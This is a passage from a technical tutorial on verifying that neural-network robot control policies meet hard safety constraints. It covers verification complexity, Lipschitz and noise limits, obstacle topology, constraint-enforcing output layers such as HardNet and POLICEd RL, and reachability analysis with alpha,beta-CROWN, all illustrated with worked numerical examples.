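Gao and colleagues' own workaround is to allow a tolerance. Given a statement whose variables all have bounded ranges, and any δ > 0, their algorithm reports either that the statement is true or that a stricter version, in which every inequality must hold with a margin of δ, is false. The proof converts the statement into a single number, built from minima and maxima like the robustness value of signal temporal logic, and the statement is true if that number is positive. The algorithm never has to determine whether the number is exactly zero, which a computer can't always do when it can only approximate the number.

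Suppose the number is the robot's smallest clearance and δ is 1 centimetre. The algorithm computes the clearance to within 2.5 millimetres and compares the result with 5 millimetres. If the result is 5 millimetres or more, the true clearance is above 2.5 millimetres and the robot is safe. If the result is less, the true clearance is below 7.5 millimetres, so the robot does not have a full centimetre. If the true clearance is 6 millimetres, the algorithm may return either answer, and both are correct.

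*Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) lists functions the theory covers, including polynomials, exponentials, trigonometric functions and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations. These functions can describe most robot models. No general method can determine in advance whether a given δ is small enough to settle the question, so in practice, if one δ doesn't settle it, an engineer tries a smaller one.

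A tolerance should not let a check pass when the condition is false. In an introductory example, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) checks that an energy-like function V decreases at each step. V cannot decrease once the robot is at the goal, so the test accepts any change below a small positive ε. Near the goal, the test can pass even if V rises slightly. Gao and colleagues' "true" answer has no such tolerance.

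### The cost of checking a network

A program can check a ReLU policy over a fixed number of steps by trying every on-off pattern of its neurons and solving a linear problem for each, but the number of patterns can make this impractical. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues argue that finding an input that satisfies linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network on it, but a method that always found violations quickly would also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

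The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy many conditions such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron per condition is enough to compute

> 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of these values equals the number of conditions only if all of them hold. The inputs could still be fractions, so for each input x between 0 and 1 two further neurons compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε). This equals ε only at x = 0 and x = 1. (The published proof requires only that it lie between 0 and ε, which every such x satisfies, so the condition has to be the equality.)

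Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed another gap. The original argument did not show that a violation has few enough digits to be checked quickly. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves the missing bound on the number of digits. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is hard even with one layer.

Later results showed that checking remains hard in several cases that might seem easier. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved under a standard assumption that it remains hard when random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 is added to every weight, so the difficulty is not limited to finely tuned networks. The gap between safe and unsafe networks and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the size of the puzzle, but the gap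 stays larger. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking is at least as hard when the weights are known only to within a tolerance, even for purely affine networks, which are easy to check when the weights are known exactly.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no verification method is essentially faster in the worst case than checking a network's affine regions one by one. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has at most about n^(hd) such regions. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, the formula gives about 10⁵¹. Because d and h are in the exponent, reducing the number of inputs or layers helps more than narrowing the layers.

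Yet researchers have proved properties of those same networks. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard. The verifier α,β-CROWN avoids most of the regions by bounding the whole computation from below with an affine function over a box of states. It splits the box only if that bound is inconclusive. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Researchers can find out whether this works for a particular policy by trying it.

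### What samples cannot show

Sometimes the robot's equations are unknown and we only have recordings of what it did. Finitely many recordings can't by themselves prove anything about the states in between. Given any model that fits the recordings and any state not among them, we can build a second model that fits equally well by adding a smooth bump around that state, narrow enough to miss every recording. The bump can be tall enough that the robot hits a wall in the second model. Since the recordings can't be used to tell the two models apart, a proof must rest on an assumption that rules out the bump.

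The usual assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the state. If the safety margin at a recorded state is m, every state closer than m/L to it is safe too. With m = 0.1 and L = 5, each recording covers a radius of 0.02. Covering a square of side 1 with a grid then takes about 1,300 recordings, while a six-dimensional cube of side 1 takes about 57 billion.

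The steepest slope between recorded states gives only a lower bound on L, so an upper bound has to come from another source. For the mechanics, it can come from known masses and motor limits, although an impact that changes a foot's speed almost instantly may leave no useful bound. For a policy whose weights are known, a program can compute an upper bound. Froese and colleagues show that guaranteeing a bound within any fixed factor of the true value is NP-hard for networks with three or more layers, so a bound that is quick to compute may be far too large. Such a bound would still be safe to use, but the proof would need many more recordings.

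### Noise without a bound

Guaranteeing a hard constraint requires a bound on the disturbance. Gaussian noise has no bound, because disturbances of every size have some probability. If the safe set and the actions are bounded, then at every step the noise pushes the robot out of the safe set with probability at least some fixed p > 0, whatever the policy does. The chance of staying safe for N steps is therefore at most (1 − p)^N, which tends to zero as N grows, so a violation is certain over unlimited time.

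The chance of a violation accumulates quickly when a robot acts many times a second. A policy that acts 50 times a second takes 180,000 steps in an hour. If the chance of violation at each step is one in a million, regardless of what happened earlier, the chance of at least one violation within the hour is 1 − 0.999999^180,000, or about 16 percent. After four hours it is about 51 percent. If one in a million is only the average for each step over many runs, the hourly chance could be anywhere from one in a million, if all the violations fall in the same few runs, to 18 percent.

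Bringing the hourly risk down to one in a million requires a risk per step of about 6 in a trillion. With Gaussian noise in one direction, the robot's distance from the boundary has to grow only from about 4.8 standard deviations to 6.8. But this calculation assumes that the noise still follows the bell curve for events that rare, which no practical test could check.

An engineer can instead assume a maximum disturbance and prove that the constraint always holds for disturbances up to that size, or keep the noise unbounded and state the probability that the constraint holds for the whole period of operation. The risk of a violation also stops accumulating if the noise stops, as it may when the robot parks and locks its brakes.

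### Getting round an obstacle

The policy may also be of a kind that can't meet the requirements. A continuous policy changes its action only slightly when the state changes slightly, and a time-invariant policy bases its action on the present state alone. Most neural policies are both. If there is a bounded obstacle, no such policy can steer a robot to a goal and hold it there from every starting point outside the obstacle without ever causing a collision.

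*Stability and stabilization* illustrates this with a dog that wants to reach a cat on the far side of a block. There must be two neighbouring positions that lead the dog round different sides. If a robot starts from each point on a ring around the obstacle, and neighbouring starts always lead to neighbouring positions, the robots form a closed loop at every moment. If they all reach the goal, the loop ends in a small area beside the obstacle, where it can shrink to a point. But a loop around an obstacle cannot shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle, so at least one robot must hit it or fail to arrive.

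Such a policy can at best succeed from almost every start. According to *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023), each round obstacle creates at least one point where the robot can stall. Stalling at least leaves the robot safe, unlike a vehicle that keeps moving.

In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) trained continuous policies to drive a simulated car past an obstacle in the middle of the road. The policies steered left when the car started on the left and right when it started on the right, but drove straight when it started near the centre. The band of dangerous starting positions was less than a centimetre wide, so a policy could look safe in tests from random positions. On a real wheeled robot, a continuous policy avoided the obstacle from the sides but hit it from the centre.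 A policy that could switch abruptly between two actions avoided it from every starting position they tried.

Zou and colleagues overstate the case for this task when they call such collisions inevitable under a continuous policy. The ring argument applies only when the starts surround the obstacle, and here they were all on one side. A continuous policy that always passed on the left could therefore be safe, though it would take a longer route from starts on the right.

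Whether a proof is possible can depend on the shape of the space as well as the number of obstacles. A camera that may point anywhere except near the sun has one forbidden zone on the sphere of directions. *Constrained Stabilization on the n-Sphere* (2019) notes that a sphere with one such zone removed has the same shape as a plane, so a continuous policy can work from every permitted direction. No continuous policy can do this when there are two forbidden zones.

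The dynamics can cause a similar problem even without obstacles. A wheeled robot can drive and turn but not slide sideways. Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021), in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, explain that no continuous, time-invariant policy can make such a robot settle at one exact position and heading. Their tests also rule out some safe sets. Suppose the robot must stay inside a circle while facing within 30 degrees of north. At the easternmost point, facing exactly north, it can drive only along the edge, so no policy can move it inward immediately. The robot could still stay in the set by standing still. The test excludes only policies that push the robot inward everywhere on the boundary, but some methods search for exactly such policies, and the test can show beforehand that none exists.

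A policy with a small memory can avoid the obstacle problem. It records "left" or "right" and keeps to that choice until the other route is clearly better, so sensor noise on the dividing line does not make it switch back and forth. A policy that depends on time can also park the wheeled robot. In both cases, the proof has to include the memory or clock in the state.

### A check before choosing a method

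1. Draw the permitted starts, the obstacles and the goal. If the starts surround an obstacle, or a wheeled robot must settle at an exact position and heading, add a memory or a clock to the policy, or relax the task, before training.
2. Find out what limits the disturbances. If nothing does, state the length of operation and an acceptable probability of violation for all of it.
3. Ask where the model comes from. If it comes only from recordings, find a Lipschitz constant that has another source, and count how many recordings it requires.
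4. If the guarantee has no end time, look for an invariant set instead of trying to predict every future step.
5. List the functions in the constraint, the dynamics and the policy. If sines remain after substitution, bound every variable and choose a δ well below the clearance the robot really has.
6. Count the policy's inputs and layers, search for a counterexample, and then time a verifier on one small box of states. If one box takes a minute and the guarantee needs a million of them, a single machine will take almost two years.

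## Building the constraint into the policy network

The most direct way to prove that a policy satisfies a constraint is to choose a network architecture that cannot violate it, whatever weights training produces. This works well for limits on the robot's actions, but it works under narrower conditions for limits on the robot's state, where the simplest proof requires the constraint boundary to be flat.

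### Exact limits on the action

The simplest method is to pass the network's output through a squashing function. If the raw output is z and a joint's torque limit is 87 newton-metres, the policy can output 87 tanh(z), which lies between −87 and 87 for every z. Clipping z to that range also works. Both methods give each action component a fixed range, but neither can handle a limit that involves several components or changes with the state.

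For a single limit of that kind, aᵀu ≤ b, where u is the action and a and b may depend on the state, a final layer can move the raw output z to the nearest permitted action:

> u = z − a · max(0, aᵀz − b) / |a|²

If the first component must be at least as large as the second, this moves (3, 5) to (4, 4).

With several limits, the nearest permitted action generally has no formula. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, settle for a permitted action that may not be the nearest, and get a formula in return. For limits of the form p ≤ Au ≤ q, their layer computes

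> u = z + A⁺ [ max(0, p − Az) − max(0, Az − q) ], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

Since AA⁺ is the identity, Au equals Az plus the bracketed term. This sum is Az with every component clipped to its range, so u satisfies every limit. The correction doesn't change components of Az that are already within range, so the result may not be the nearest permitted action. For example, suppose the limits are u₁ ≤ 1 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, and the raw output is (2, −1.5). The nearest permitted action is (1, −1.5), but the layer returns (1, −0.5) because it keeps u₁ + u₂ at 0.5.

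The formula requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so the number of two-sided limits cannot exceed the number of action components. Suppose a one-dimensional action u must satisfy both u ≤ 1 and u ≤ 2, and the raw output is 3. AAᵀ has no inverse, and the standard substitute for A⁺ averages the two excesses, 2 and 1. Subtracting that average from 3 gives an action of 1.5, which violates u ≤ 1.

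*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by trying many subsets of the limits. For each subset, the layer moves the output to a point where those limits hold with equality. It discards points that break another limit and returns the remaining point closest to the original output. At least one point always remains, because some subset describes a corner, edge or face that lies entirely within the permitted set. With 20 limits and seven action components, there are 137,979 subsets. On a test problem with five outputs, the layer took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 inputs. HardNet took less than 2 milliseconds but slightly violated almost every equality constraint.

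Such a layer could in principle prevent the network from representing good policies. Min and Azizan prove that it doesn't. Let u* be the action of any policy that respects the limits. Since Au* is already within its range, clipping moves Az by no more than the distance from Az to Au*, which gives

> |u − u*| ≤ (1 + ‖A⁺‖ ‖A‖) · |z − u*|

A large enough plain network can bring z, and therefore the corrected output u, arbitrarily close to u*. This theorem assumes that A varies continuously over a closed, bounded set of states, which keeps the factor in front finite. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network. For example, with one action and one limit, changing a raw output that is already beyond the limit doesn't change the action, so the gradient there is zero and training can stall.

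For convex limits with curved boundaries, such as a disc of permitted forces, a version of HardNet finds the nearest permitted action by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. Numerical solvers stop within a tolerance, so the action can fall slightly outside the limits. The exact formulas place corrected actions right on the boundary, where rounding can push them over it. In both cases, an engineer should tighten the limits slightly.

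### Nonlinear limits and repeated correction

Most methods for general nonlinear limits correct the output repeatedly, and they satisfy the constraint only as the corrections converge. DC3 (2021) computes some outputs from the others so that the equality constraints hold, then takes gradient steps to reduce violations of the inequalities. Min and Azizan note that DC3 guarantees convergence only for linear constraints and that its performance depends on the number and size of the steps. In one experiment, they required the output to avoid certain regions, trained networks on inputs between −1.2 and 1.2, and tested them on inputs between −2 and 2. The largest violation averaged 2.31 for DC3, 3.16 for a plain network and 3.70 for a network trained with a penalty, while HardNet had no violations.

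Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a similar approach for reinforcement learning in *Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints*. The policy network outputs some components of the action, and an equation solver computes the rest from the equality constraints. Small steps then reduce any violation of the inequality constraints while moving along the surface where the equalities hold. They prove that the steps stay on this surface if the equalities are linear. If the surface is curved, each step follows a tangent and leaves it. On a unit circle, a step of length 0.1 ends 0.005 outside the circle. A step of 0.001 ends only 0.0000005 outside, but moving half a unit then takes 500 steps. Ding and colleagues recommend a step factor below 0.001.

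*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) replaces each nonlinear constraint with its affine approximation at the current output, corrects the output and repeats. Suppose an action must satisfy u² ≤ 1 and the raw output is 2. Near 2, u² is approximately 4u − 4, which falls to 1 at u = 1.25. Two more corrections give 1.025 and 1.0003. All three values still exceed 1 because the tangent to a parabola lies below the parabola. Goertzen and colleagues add a damping term and prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the method satisfies the constraints to any chosen tolerance. The follow-up, *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026), also describes the violations as coming arbitrarily close to zero.

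The engineer can compensate for this by giving the layer a tighter limit. With u² ≤ 0.98, the third correction gives 0.990, which satisfies the original constraint. Three corrections may not be enough for another raw output, though. Checking the final action against the original constraint takes little computation, but the robot needs a fallback action for when the check fails.

*DiffSlack* (2026) uses learnable slack variables but also describes an alternative, Homeomorphic Projection. This method uses an invertible network to map the constraint set to a ball, then searches along a radius by bisection. If the search starts from a permitted action and returns the last one that passed the constraint check, the result satisfies the constraint exactly.

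### A permitted action can still lead to a crash

A layer that limits the action does not by itself keep the state safe. If the wheeled robot has less room than it needs to stop, every permitted acceleration leads to a crash.

Suppose the engineer instead makes the layer permit only actions that keep the robot out of the wall at the next time step, a tenth of a second later. A robot driving at a steady 2 metres per second can get as close as 0.19 metres to the wall before the layer applies the brakes. Full braking then brings it exactly to the wall, still moving at 1.8 metres per second. Staying out of the wall for one more step would take a deceleration of 36 metres per second squared, more than the brakes can provide, so no permitted action remains. This violates the assumption in HardNet's proof that at least one permitted action always exists.

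The layer therefore needs a constraint that keeps the robot in a control-invariant set. This constraint usually comes from a barrier function, whose rate of change often gives an affine limit on the action, though some layers derive it from a backup policy instead. Min and Azizan trained a simulated wheeled robot with barrier constraints for two elliptical obstacles. The robot never violated these constraints, and its average cost was 519, compared with 948 for a method that only corrected a fixed controller at each step.

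HardNet restricts the number of limits, and a problem with two obstacles and two action components just meets that restriction. Zhao and colleagues used three obstacles and added limits on position and speed. HardNet then violated 2.6 percent of the constraints and hit obstacles, while CAffNet violated none but had nearly twice the cost. When they attached their layer to a network trained without it, the robot got stuck near an obstacle, which is a good reason to train with the layer.

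### POLICEd RL, step by step

In these control tasks, the engineer has to know the robot's dynamics and find a barrier function. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, require neither. They treat the robot as a black box, which they can run from any state without knowing its equations f. They assume no disturbances and a single affine constraint Cs ≤ d, where s is the state and C is a row of fixed numbers. The constraint must have relative degree 1, so the action directly affects the rate at which Cs changes. The method has four steps:

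1. **Define a buffer.** It contains all the states with d − r ≤ Cs ≤ d, which form a strip of width r in front of the boundary. The state space is bounded and has flat sides, so the buffer has finitely many corners, or vertices.
2. **Make the policy affine in the buffer.** POLICE, an algorithm by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, adds an extra bias to each layer so that no ReLU neuron switches on or off inside the buffer. Corners are enough to establish this, because an affine function that is positive at every corner is positive everywhere between them. Inside the buffer, the policy is then μ(s) = Ds + e, where training can still change D and e.
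3. **Measure the nonlinearity of the dynamics.** The number ε must be large enough that some affine formula satisfies |Cf(s, a) − C(As + Ba + c)| ≤ ε for every state s in the buffer and every permitted action a.
4. **Train until the policy passes a test at every vertex v:**

> Cf(v, μ(v)) ≤ −2ε

The theorem states that a robot starting with Cs < d never violates the constraint as long as it stays in the state space for which the engineer defined the buffer.

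The proof uses the affine formula to extend the bound from the vertices to the rest of the buffer. The formula's rate of change for Cs differs from the true rate by at most ε. At each vertex, the true rate is at most −2ε, so the formula's rate is at most −ε. With an affine policy, the formula's rate is an affine function of the state alone. Every state in the buffer is a weighted average of the vertices, so the formula's rate there is the same weighted average of its rates at the vertices, and is also at most −ε. The true rate is therefore never positive in the buffer. The robot cannot reach the boundary, because it would have to cross the buffer and Cs would have to increase at some moment on the way. The test uses 2ε because the proof allows for the error twice, once in going from the true dynamics to the formula and once in going back.

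A simulator works in time steps, so the buffer must also be wide enough that the robot cannot jump across it in one step. For a point moving at up to 1 unit per second in steps of 0.1 seconds, a width of 0.1 is enough.

The method does not combine well with the squashing functions described earlier, because tanh is not piecewise affine and clipping can introduce a new kink inside the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues therefore penalise actions outside the limits during training. If the permitted actions form a convex set, the engineer can then verify that the policy stays within the limits throughout the buffer by checking its action at each of the buffer's vertices.

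Given A, B, c and flat-sided action limits, a linear program can determine whether any affine policy passes the vertex test. Training may not find such a policy even if one exists.

### The pendulum and the arm

In Bouvier and colleagues' first realistic test, a cart balances a pole. When the pole is tilted between 0.1 and 0.2 radians, it must not tilt further, so its angular velocity must stay at or below zero. They estimated ε at about 0.7, so the pole's angular acceleration had to be −1.4 radians per second squared or less at every vertex. Their policy met this condition at all vertices after 1,180 training episodes. A standard policy with the same training and penalties never met it over the whole buffer.

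The guarantee depends on the estimate of 0.7 for ε. Bouvier and colleagues sampled states and actions, estimated the rates of change from single time steps and fitted an affine formula by least squares. The largest error at the samples may be smaller than the largest error over the whole buffer. If the true value were 0.8, a policy that passed the test with 0.7 could still let the angular speed rise at 0.2 radians per second squared. Bouvier and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if ε is too low, and they leave bounding it in high dimensions to future work.

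In the second test, a simulated arm with seven joints had to reach a target without its hand entering a forbidden block just above the target. The state consists of seven joint angles and three hand coordinates, and the action is a small change in each joint angle. The table gives results from 500 episodes per method. TD3 is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, here trained with a penalty for violations. CPO keeps the expected cost within a set limit, and PPO-Barrier learns a barrier function along with the policy.

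| Method | Reached the target | Reached it without a violation | Kept the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 93.4% | 100% |
| CPO | 2.0% | 2.0% | 89.9% |
| PPO-Barrier | 100% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| TD3 | 75.8% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| POLICEd RL, trained without a penalty | 48.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% |

CPO's high safety score comes from a policy that rarely reached the target. Making the policy affine near the block makes the vertex test possible, but the policy still has to learn to pass it. Without a penalty, it violated the constraint in most episodes (last row).

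The 100 percent figure was measured over 500 episodes. The theorem does not guarantee it, because the theorem covers one flat boundary and the block has six faces. Bouvier and colleagues describe a buffer surrounding the block on all sides, but by their published dimensions the buffer extends 0.01 beyond the block at each side, 0.04 above it, and not at all below it, where the target is.

Bounding ε would also take far more data than training did. A grid with only three values for each joint angle and each action component has 4.8 million points, whereas the policy converged after about 150,000 samples. And if the buffer spans the full range of every joint, most of its 1,024 corners are impossible combinations of joint angles and hand position, so nobody can test the policy there by running the arm.

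### Constraints with inertia

The arm's actions changed its joint angles directly. If the action is a force, the robot may already be moving toward the boundary when it enters the buffer, and no policy can stop it at once. In their paper on constraints of high relative degree, Bouvier and colleagues give the buffer a sloping upper edge. Let y be the constrained quantity, y_max its limit and y_min the value at which the buffer begins. The buffer contains only states with

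> ẏ ≤ β(y_max − y)

where ẏ is the rate of change of y, and β is the highest speed allowed at the start of the buffer divided by its length, y_max − y_min. For relative degree 2, the test at each vertex becomes ÿ ≤ −2ε − βẏ. The same averaging argument shows that ÿ ≤ −βẏ throughout the buffer, so the sum ẏ + βy never increases. If it is below βy_max when the robot enters, it stays below, and the permitted speed shrinks to zero as y approaches its limit.

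For the pole, the limit is now a tilt of 0.2 radians, and the buffer starts at 0.1 radians, where the highest permitted speed is 1 radian per second. This gives β = 10. With an estimated ε of 0.53, the policy must produce an angular acceleration of −11.06 radians per second squared or less at the buffer's fastest corner. Constant braking could stop the pole within the same 0.1 radians with a deceleration of only 5 radians per second squared. The policy needs more because the buffer's sloping edge is a straight line, while constant braking follows a parabola. Following the line doubles the deceleration needed at the start, before adding the margin for ε.

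The guarantee covers only trajectories that enter the buffer below its sloping edge, and only while the remaining state variables, here the cart's position and speed, stay within the buffer's range. It does not cover a pole rotating faster than 1 radian per second when it reaches 0.1 radians. The method also worked in a simulated space shuttle landing, where the angle of attack affects lift nonlinearly. In the trajectories Bouvier and colleagues plot, the shuttle lands softly under their policy but hits the ground too fast under a standard one.

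### Why the vertex test fails for a round obstacle

Suppose a robot must stay out of a round pillar, and its velocity equals its action. The dynamics are exactly affine, so ε would be zero for any flat boundary. With the pillar as the disc of radius 1 around the origin, let

> h(s) = s₁² + s₂² − 1

which is positive outside the pillar and zero on its edge. The region between two circles has no corners, so take the square 1 ≤ s₁ ≤ 2, −1 ≤ s₂ ≤ 1 as the buffer. It touches the pillar only at (1, 0). Let the policy be μ(s) = (−0.4, s₂), which is affine. The rate of change of h is then

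> 2s₁ · (−0.4) + 2s₂ · s₂ = −0.8s₁ + 2s₂²

The rate is 1.2 at the two corners nearest the pillar, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 0.4 at the other two. These positive rates don't guarantee that the robot is moving away from the pillar everywhere in the buffer. At (1, 0) the rate is −0.8, and the robot is entering the pillar. If it starts at (2, 0), it drives straight ahead and hits the pillar after 2.5 seconds.

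With a flat boundary, C is the same everywhere, so an affine policy and affine dynamics give an affine rate. For the pillar, the gradient of h replaces C. This gradient is 2s, which changes from point to point, and multiplying it by an affine policy gives a quadratic, whose values at the corners don't bound its values in between.

The error tends to make a policy look safer than it is. For example, a policy that pushes the robot directly away from the pillar, μ(s) = ks with k positive, gives a rate of 2k(s₁² + s₂²), which is 4k at the two nearest corners but only 2k at (1, 0). If the robot instead had to stay inside a circle, a policy pushing it toward the centre would give a rate of −2k(s₁² + s₂²), and the corners would again overstate safety because the least negative values lie between them.

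Including the curvature in ε would make the theorem valid again. However, if each component of the velocity can range from −1 to 1, the best affine approximation to the rate of h over this buffer is off by up to 3. The test would then require h to rise at a rate of at least 6 at every corner. At (1, 1), driving away at full speed achieves only 4, so no policy could pass. Halving the square's sides while keeping it against the pillar reduces ε to 1.5, and a robot at full speed can then just reach the required rate of 3. But a square that small covers only a short stretch of the pillar's edge, and POLICE can make the network affine in only one region.

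### Flat faces and what they cost

Another repair is to enclose the pillar in a polygon and keep the robot outside it. A square around the disc covers 27 percent more area than the disc, a regular octagon 5.5 percent more, and a 16-sided polygon 1.3 percent more. The octagon's corners stick out by 8 percent of the radius. The vertex test is valid for each face because the face is flat. For the face s₁ = 1, the policy in the example moves the robot toward the face at a speed of 0.4 at every corner of the buffer, so the policy now correctly fails the test.

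The robot needs to be beyond only one of the octagon's eight flat faces, and which one can change as it moves. When velocity equals action, a single affine policy can still keep the robot from crossing any of them. For any point c inside the octagon, μ(s) = k(s − c) moves the robot away from every face, and the engineer can test each face at the corners of its own strip. For a robot with nonlinear dynamics, finding one affine policy that works for every face is much harder.

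Zhao and colleagues handled the "or" by smoothing the maximum of the distances to the faces, as described earlier for the square, with ν = 10 per metre. For an octagon around a pillar with a radius of one metre, the same setting would keep the robot about 20 centimetres away from the middle of each face. That margin takes up far more room than the octagon's protruding corners.

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) avoids smoothing. It assumes that the dynamics are piecewise affine and known exactly. For any state, the actions that keep the next state in the safe set then form a union of flat-sided sets. A second network estimates which of these sets is closest to the raw action, and a projection layer moves the action into it. If the estimate is wrong, the resulting action is worse than necessary but still keeps the next state in the safe set.

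The safe set must be control-invariant, and Chung and Kousik say this limits the method to simple systems in practice. They tested it on double integrators, where the action sets the acceleration, as it does for the robot facing the wall. The policies were safe in every case on the verified sets, and their task loss was a third of the loss from an earlier method, which repairs an unsafe network after training. But the constraint applies only at the time steps. If a fast robot is beyond one face of the octagon at one step and beyond another face at the next, it may have passed through the pillar between steps, so the steps must be short enough to rule this out.

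Chung and Kousik can also train a ReLU network to mark out the safe set. An earlier method retrained such a network whenever its verifier could not rule out a violation, which shrank the set even when the violation was not real. Before retraining, Chung and Kousik check each suspected violation with an exact program, and their certified sets are more than three times as large as the earlier method's.

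The vertex test requires much more computation in high dimensions, because a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ vertices. For a robot with 30 joints, whose state includes a position and a speed for each, the box has about 10¹⁸ vertices. A simulator testing a billion of them per second would need 36 years.

The engineer can avoid most of this work by using the affine formula from the fit that gave ε. A program can find the largest value of an affine function over a box by picking, for each coordinate, the end of its range that gives the larger term, then adding the n terms and the constant. If this value is at most −ε, the proof holds without a test at each vertex. But the engineer still needs a valid upper bound on ε, and extending the buffer can increase ε but never reduce it.

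## Bounding where the robot can go over a fixed time

An engineer can also prove a policy safe after training, without having built the constraint into its network. For a limited time, this means working out everywhere the robot could be. The reachable set at a given step contains every state the closed loop can be in at that step, from any permitted start and under any disturbance within the bound. Computing it exactly is usually impractical for nonlinear dynamics and a neural policy, so programs compute an enclosure, a simpler set that is certain to contain it. If no enclosure up to the horizon touches a forbidden state, the policy is safe until then. (A proof for unlimited time needs an invariant set instead. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a related method, finds the states that the best possible policy could keep safe.)

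### Why plain intervals fail

The simplest enclosure is a separate range for each variable. Suppose a robot's position x changes at each step by the rule x' = x + 0.1u, the policy is u = −x, and x starts between −1 and 1. Substituting the policy gives x' = 0.9x, so after ten steps x lies within ±0.9¹⁰, or about ±0.35.

Interval arithmetic bounds each operation separately. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does u, and x + 0.1u therefore lies between −1.1 and 1.1. The upper end would require x = 1 and u = 1 together, which is impossible because the policy returns −1 at x = 1. Because interval arithmetic ignores this dependence, the range grows by 10 percent at every step and reaches ±2.6 after ten. The robot is settling toward zero, but the computed bounds do not rule out that it diverges.

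### Keeping the link with straight lines

Linear bound propagation keeps the link by bounding each quantity between two affine functions of the starting state instead of two numbers. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses this method. For every nonlinear operation it needs one line below the true function and one above it, valid over the range its inputs can take. In their tutorial on the program, Li and colleagues give these lines:

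| Operation | Range | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | z from p < 0 to q > 0 | αz, for any α from 0 to 1 | q(z − p)/(q − p) |
| sin z | z within 0 to π | chord between the end points | a tangent |
| sin z | z within −π to 0 | a tangent | chord between the end points |
| xy | x from p to q, y from r to s | rx + py − pr | rx + qy − qr |

If a ReLU's input cannot change sign, the ReLU is affine and needs no approximation. When the range for sine includes both signs, both bounding lines are tangents. For the product xy, neither x − p nor y − r can be negative, so (x − p)(y − r) ≥ 0, which expands to the lower bound xy ≥ rx + py − pr.

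To see how the lines combine, write the policy u = −x as a network with two neurons, a = ReLU(−x) and b = ReLU(x), and output u = a − b. The next position is then x + 0.1a − 0.1b. To bound it from above, the backward pass starts at this output and replaces the neurons one layer at a time. The coefficient of a is positive, so a's upper line applies, which is (1 − x)/2. The coefficient of b is negative, so b's lower line applies, which is αx. This gives

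> x' ≤ x + 0.1 · (1 − x)/2 − 0.1 · αx = (0.95 − 0.1α)x + 0.05

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.1α. With α = 0 the upper bound is 1.0, which is tighter than the interval's 1.1, and with α = 1 it is 0.9, which is exact. The lower bound is −0.9 by symmetry. Repeating the calculation from each new range gives the true range of ±0.35 after ten steps.

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the best one without risking a false proof. α,β-CROWN does this by gradient ascent. The ReLU lines also depend on p and q, so the program must first bound each neuron's input. Running the same backward pass from that neuron to the start gives the tightest bounds. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training.

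### Splitting the starting region

Lines fit a curve better over a shorter range. The chord of the sine and its tangent at the midpoint are up to 0.077 apart for headings between 0 and 1 radian, but at most 0.010 apart between 0 and 0.5 radians. If the bound over a box of starting states is too loose to prove the property, branch-and-bound cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half. In the two-neuron example, after a cut at x = 0, each neuron is either always on or always off within each half, so the lines are exact for any α.

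Splitting can make even plain interval bounds tight enough to prove a safety limit. Suppose x must never exceed 1.5. With one interval, the upper bound after ten steps is 2.59, which is too high to prove that x stays within the limit. Using two intervals, from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1, lowers the bound to 1.47, which proves it does. Four intervals lower it to 0.91, and eight to 0.63.

This takes a lot of computation when many state variables are uncertain, because halving every side of a box in six dimensions makes 64 boxes. α,β-CROWN can therefore cut just one side. It usually multiplies each side's length by the size of that variable's coefficient in the affine bound and cuts the side with the largest product. If the bound is 3x + 0.1y, with x ranging over 1 unit and y over 10, the products are 3 and 1, so it cuts x even though y has the longer range.

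The program can also split on a neuron, treating it as on in one case and off in the other. Each case fixes the sign of the neuron's input, but the backward pass does not use this fact by itself. The β in the program's name stands for multipliers that add it to the bound. Ladner and colleagues report that, for smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver after using its own bounds to narrow each neuron's range.

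### Policy, dynamics and constraint in one calculation

This also works for functions that are not neural networks. α,β-CROWN accepts any computation graph, a series of elementary operations in which each result feeds later ones. An engineer can chain the policy, then the dynamics, then a curved constraint into one graph and compute a lower bound on its single output, the safety margin.

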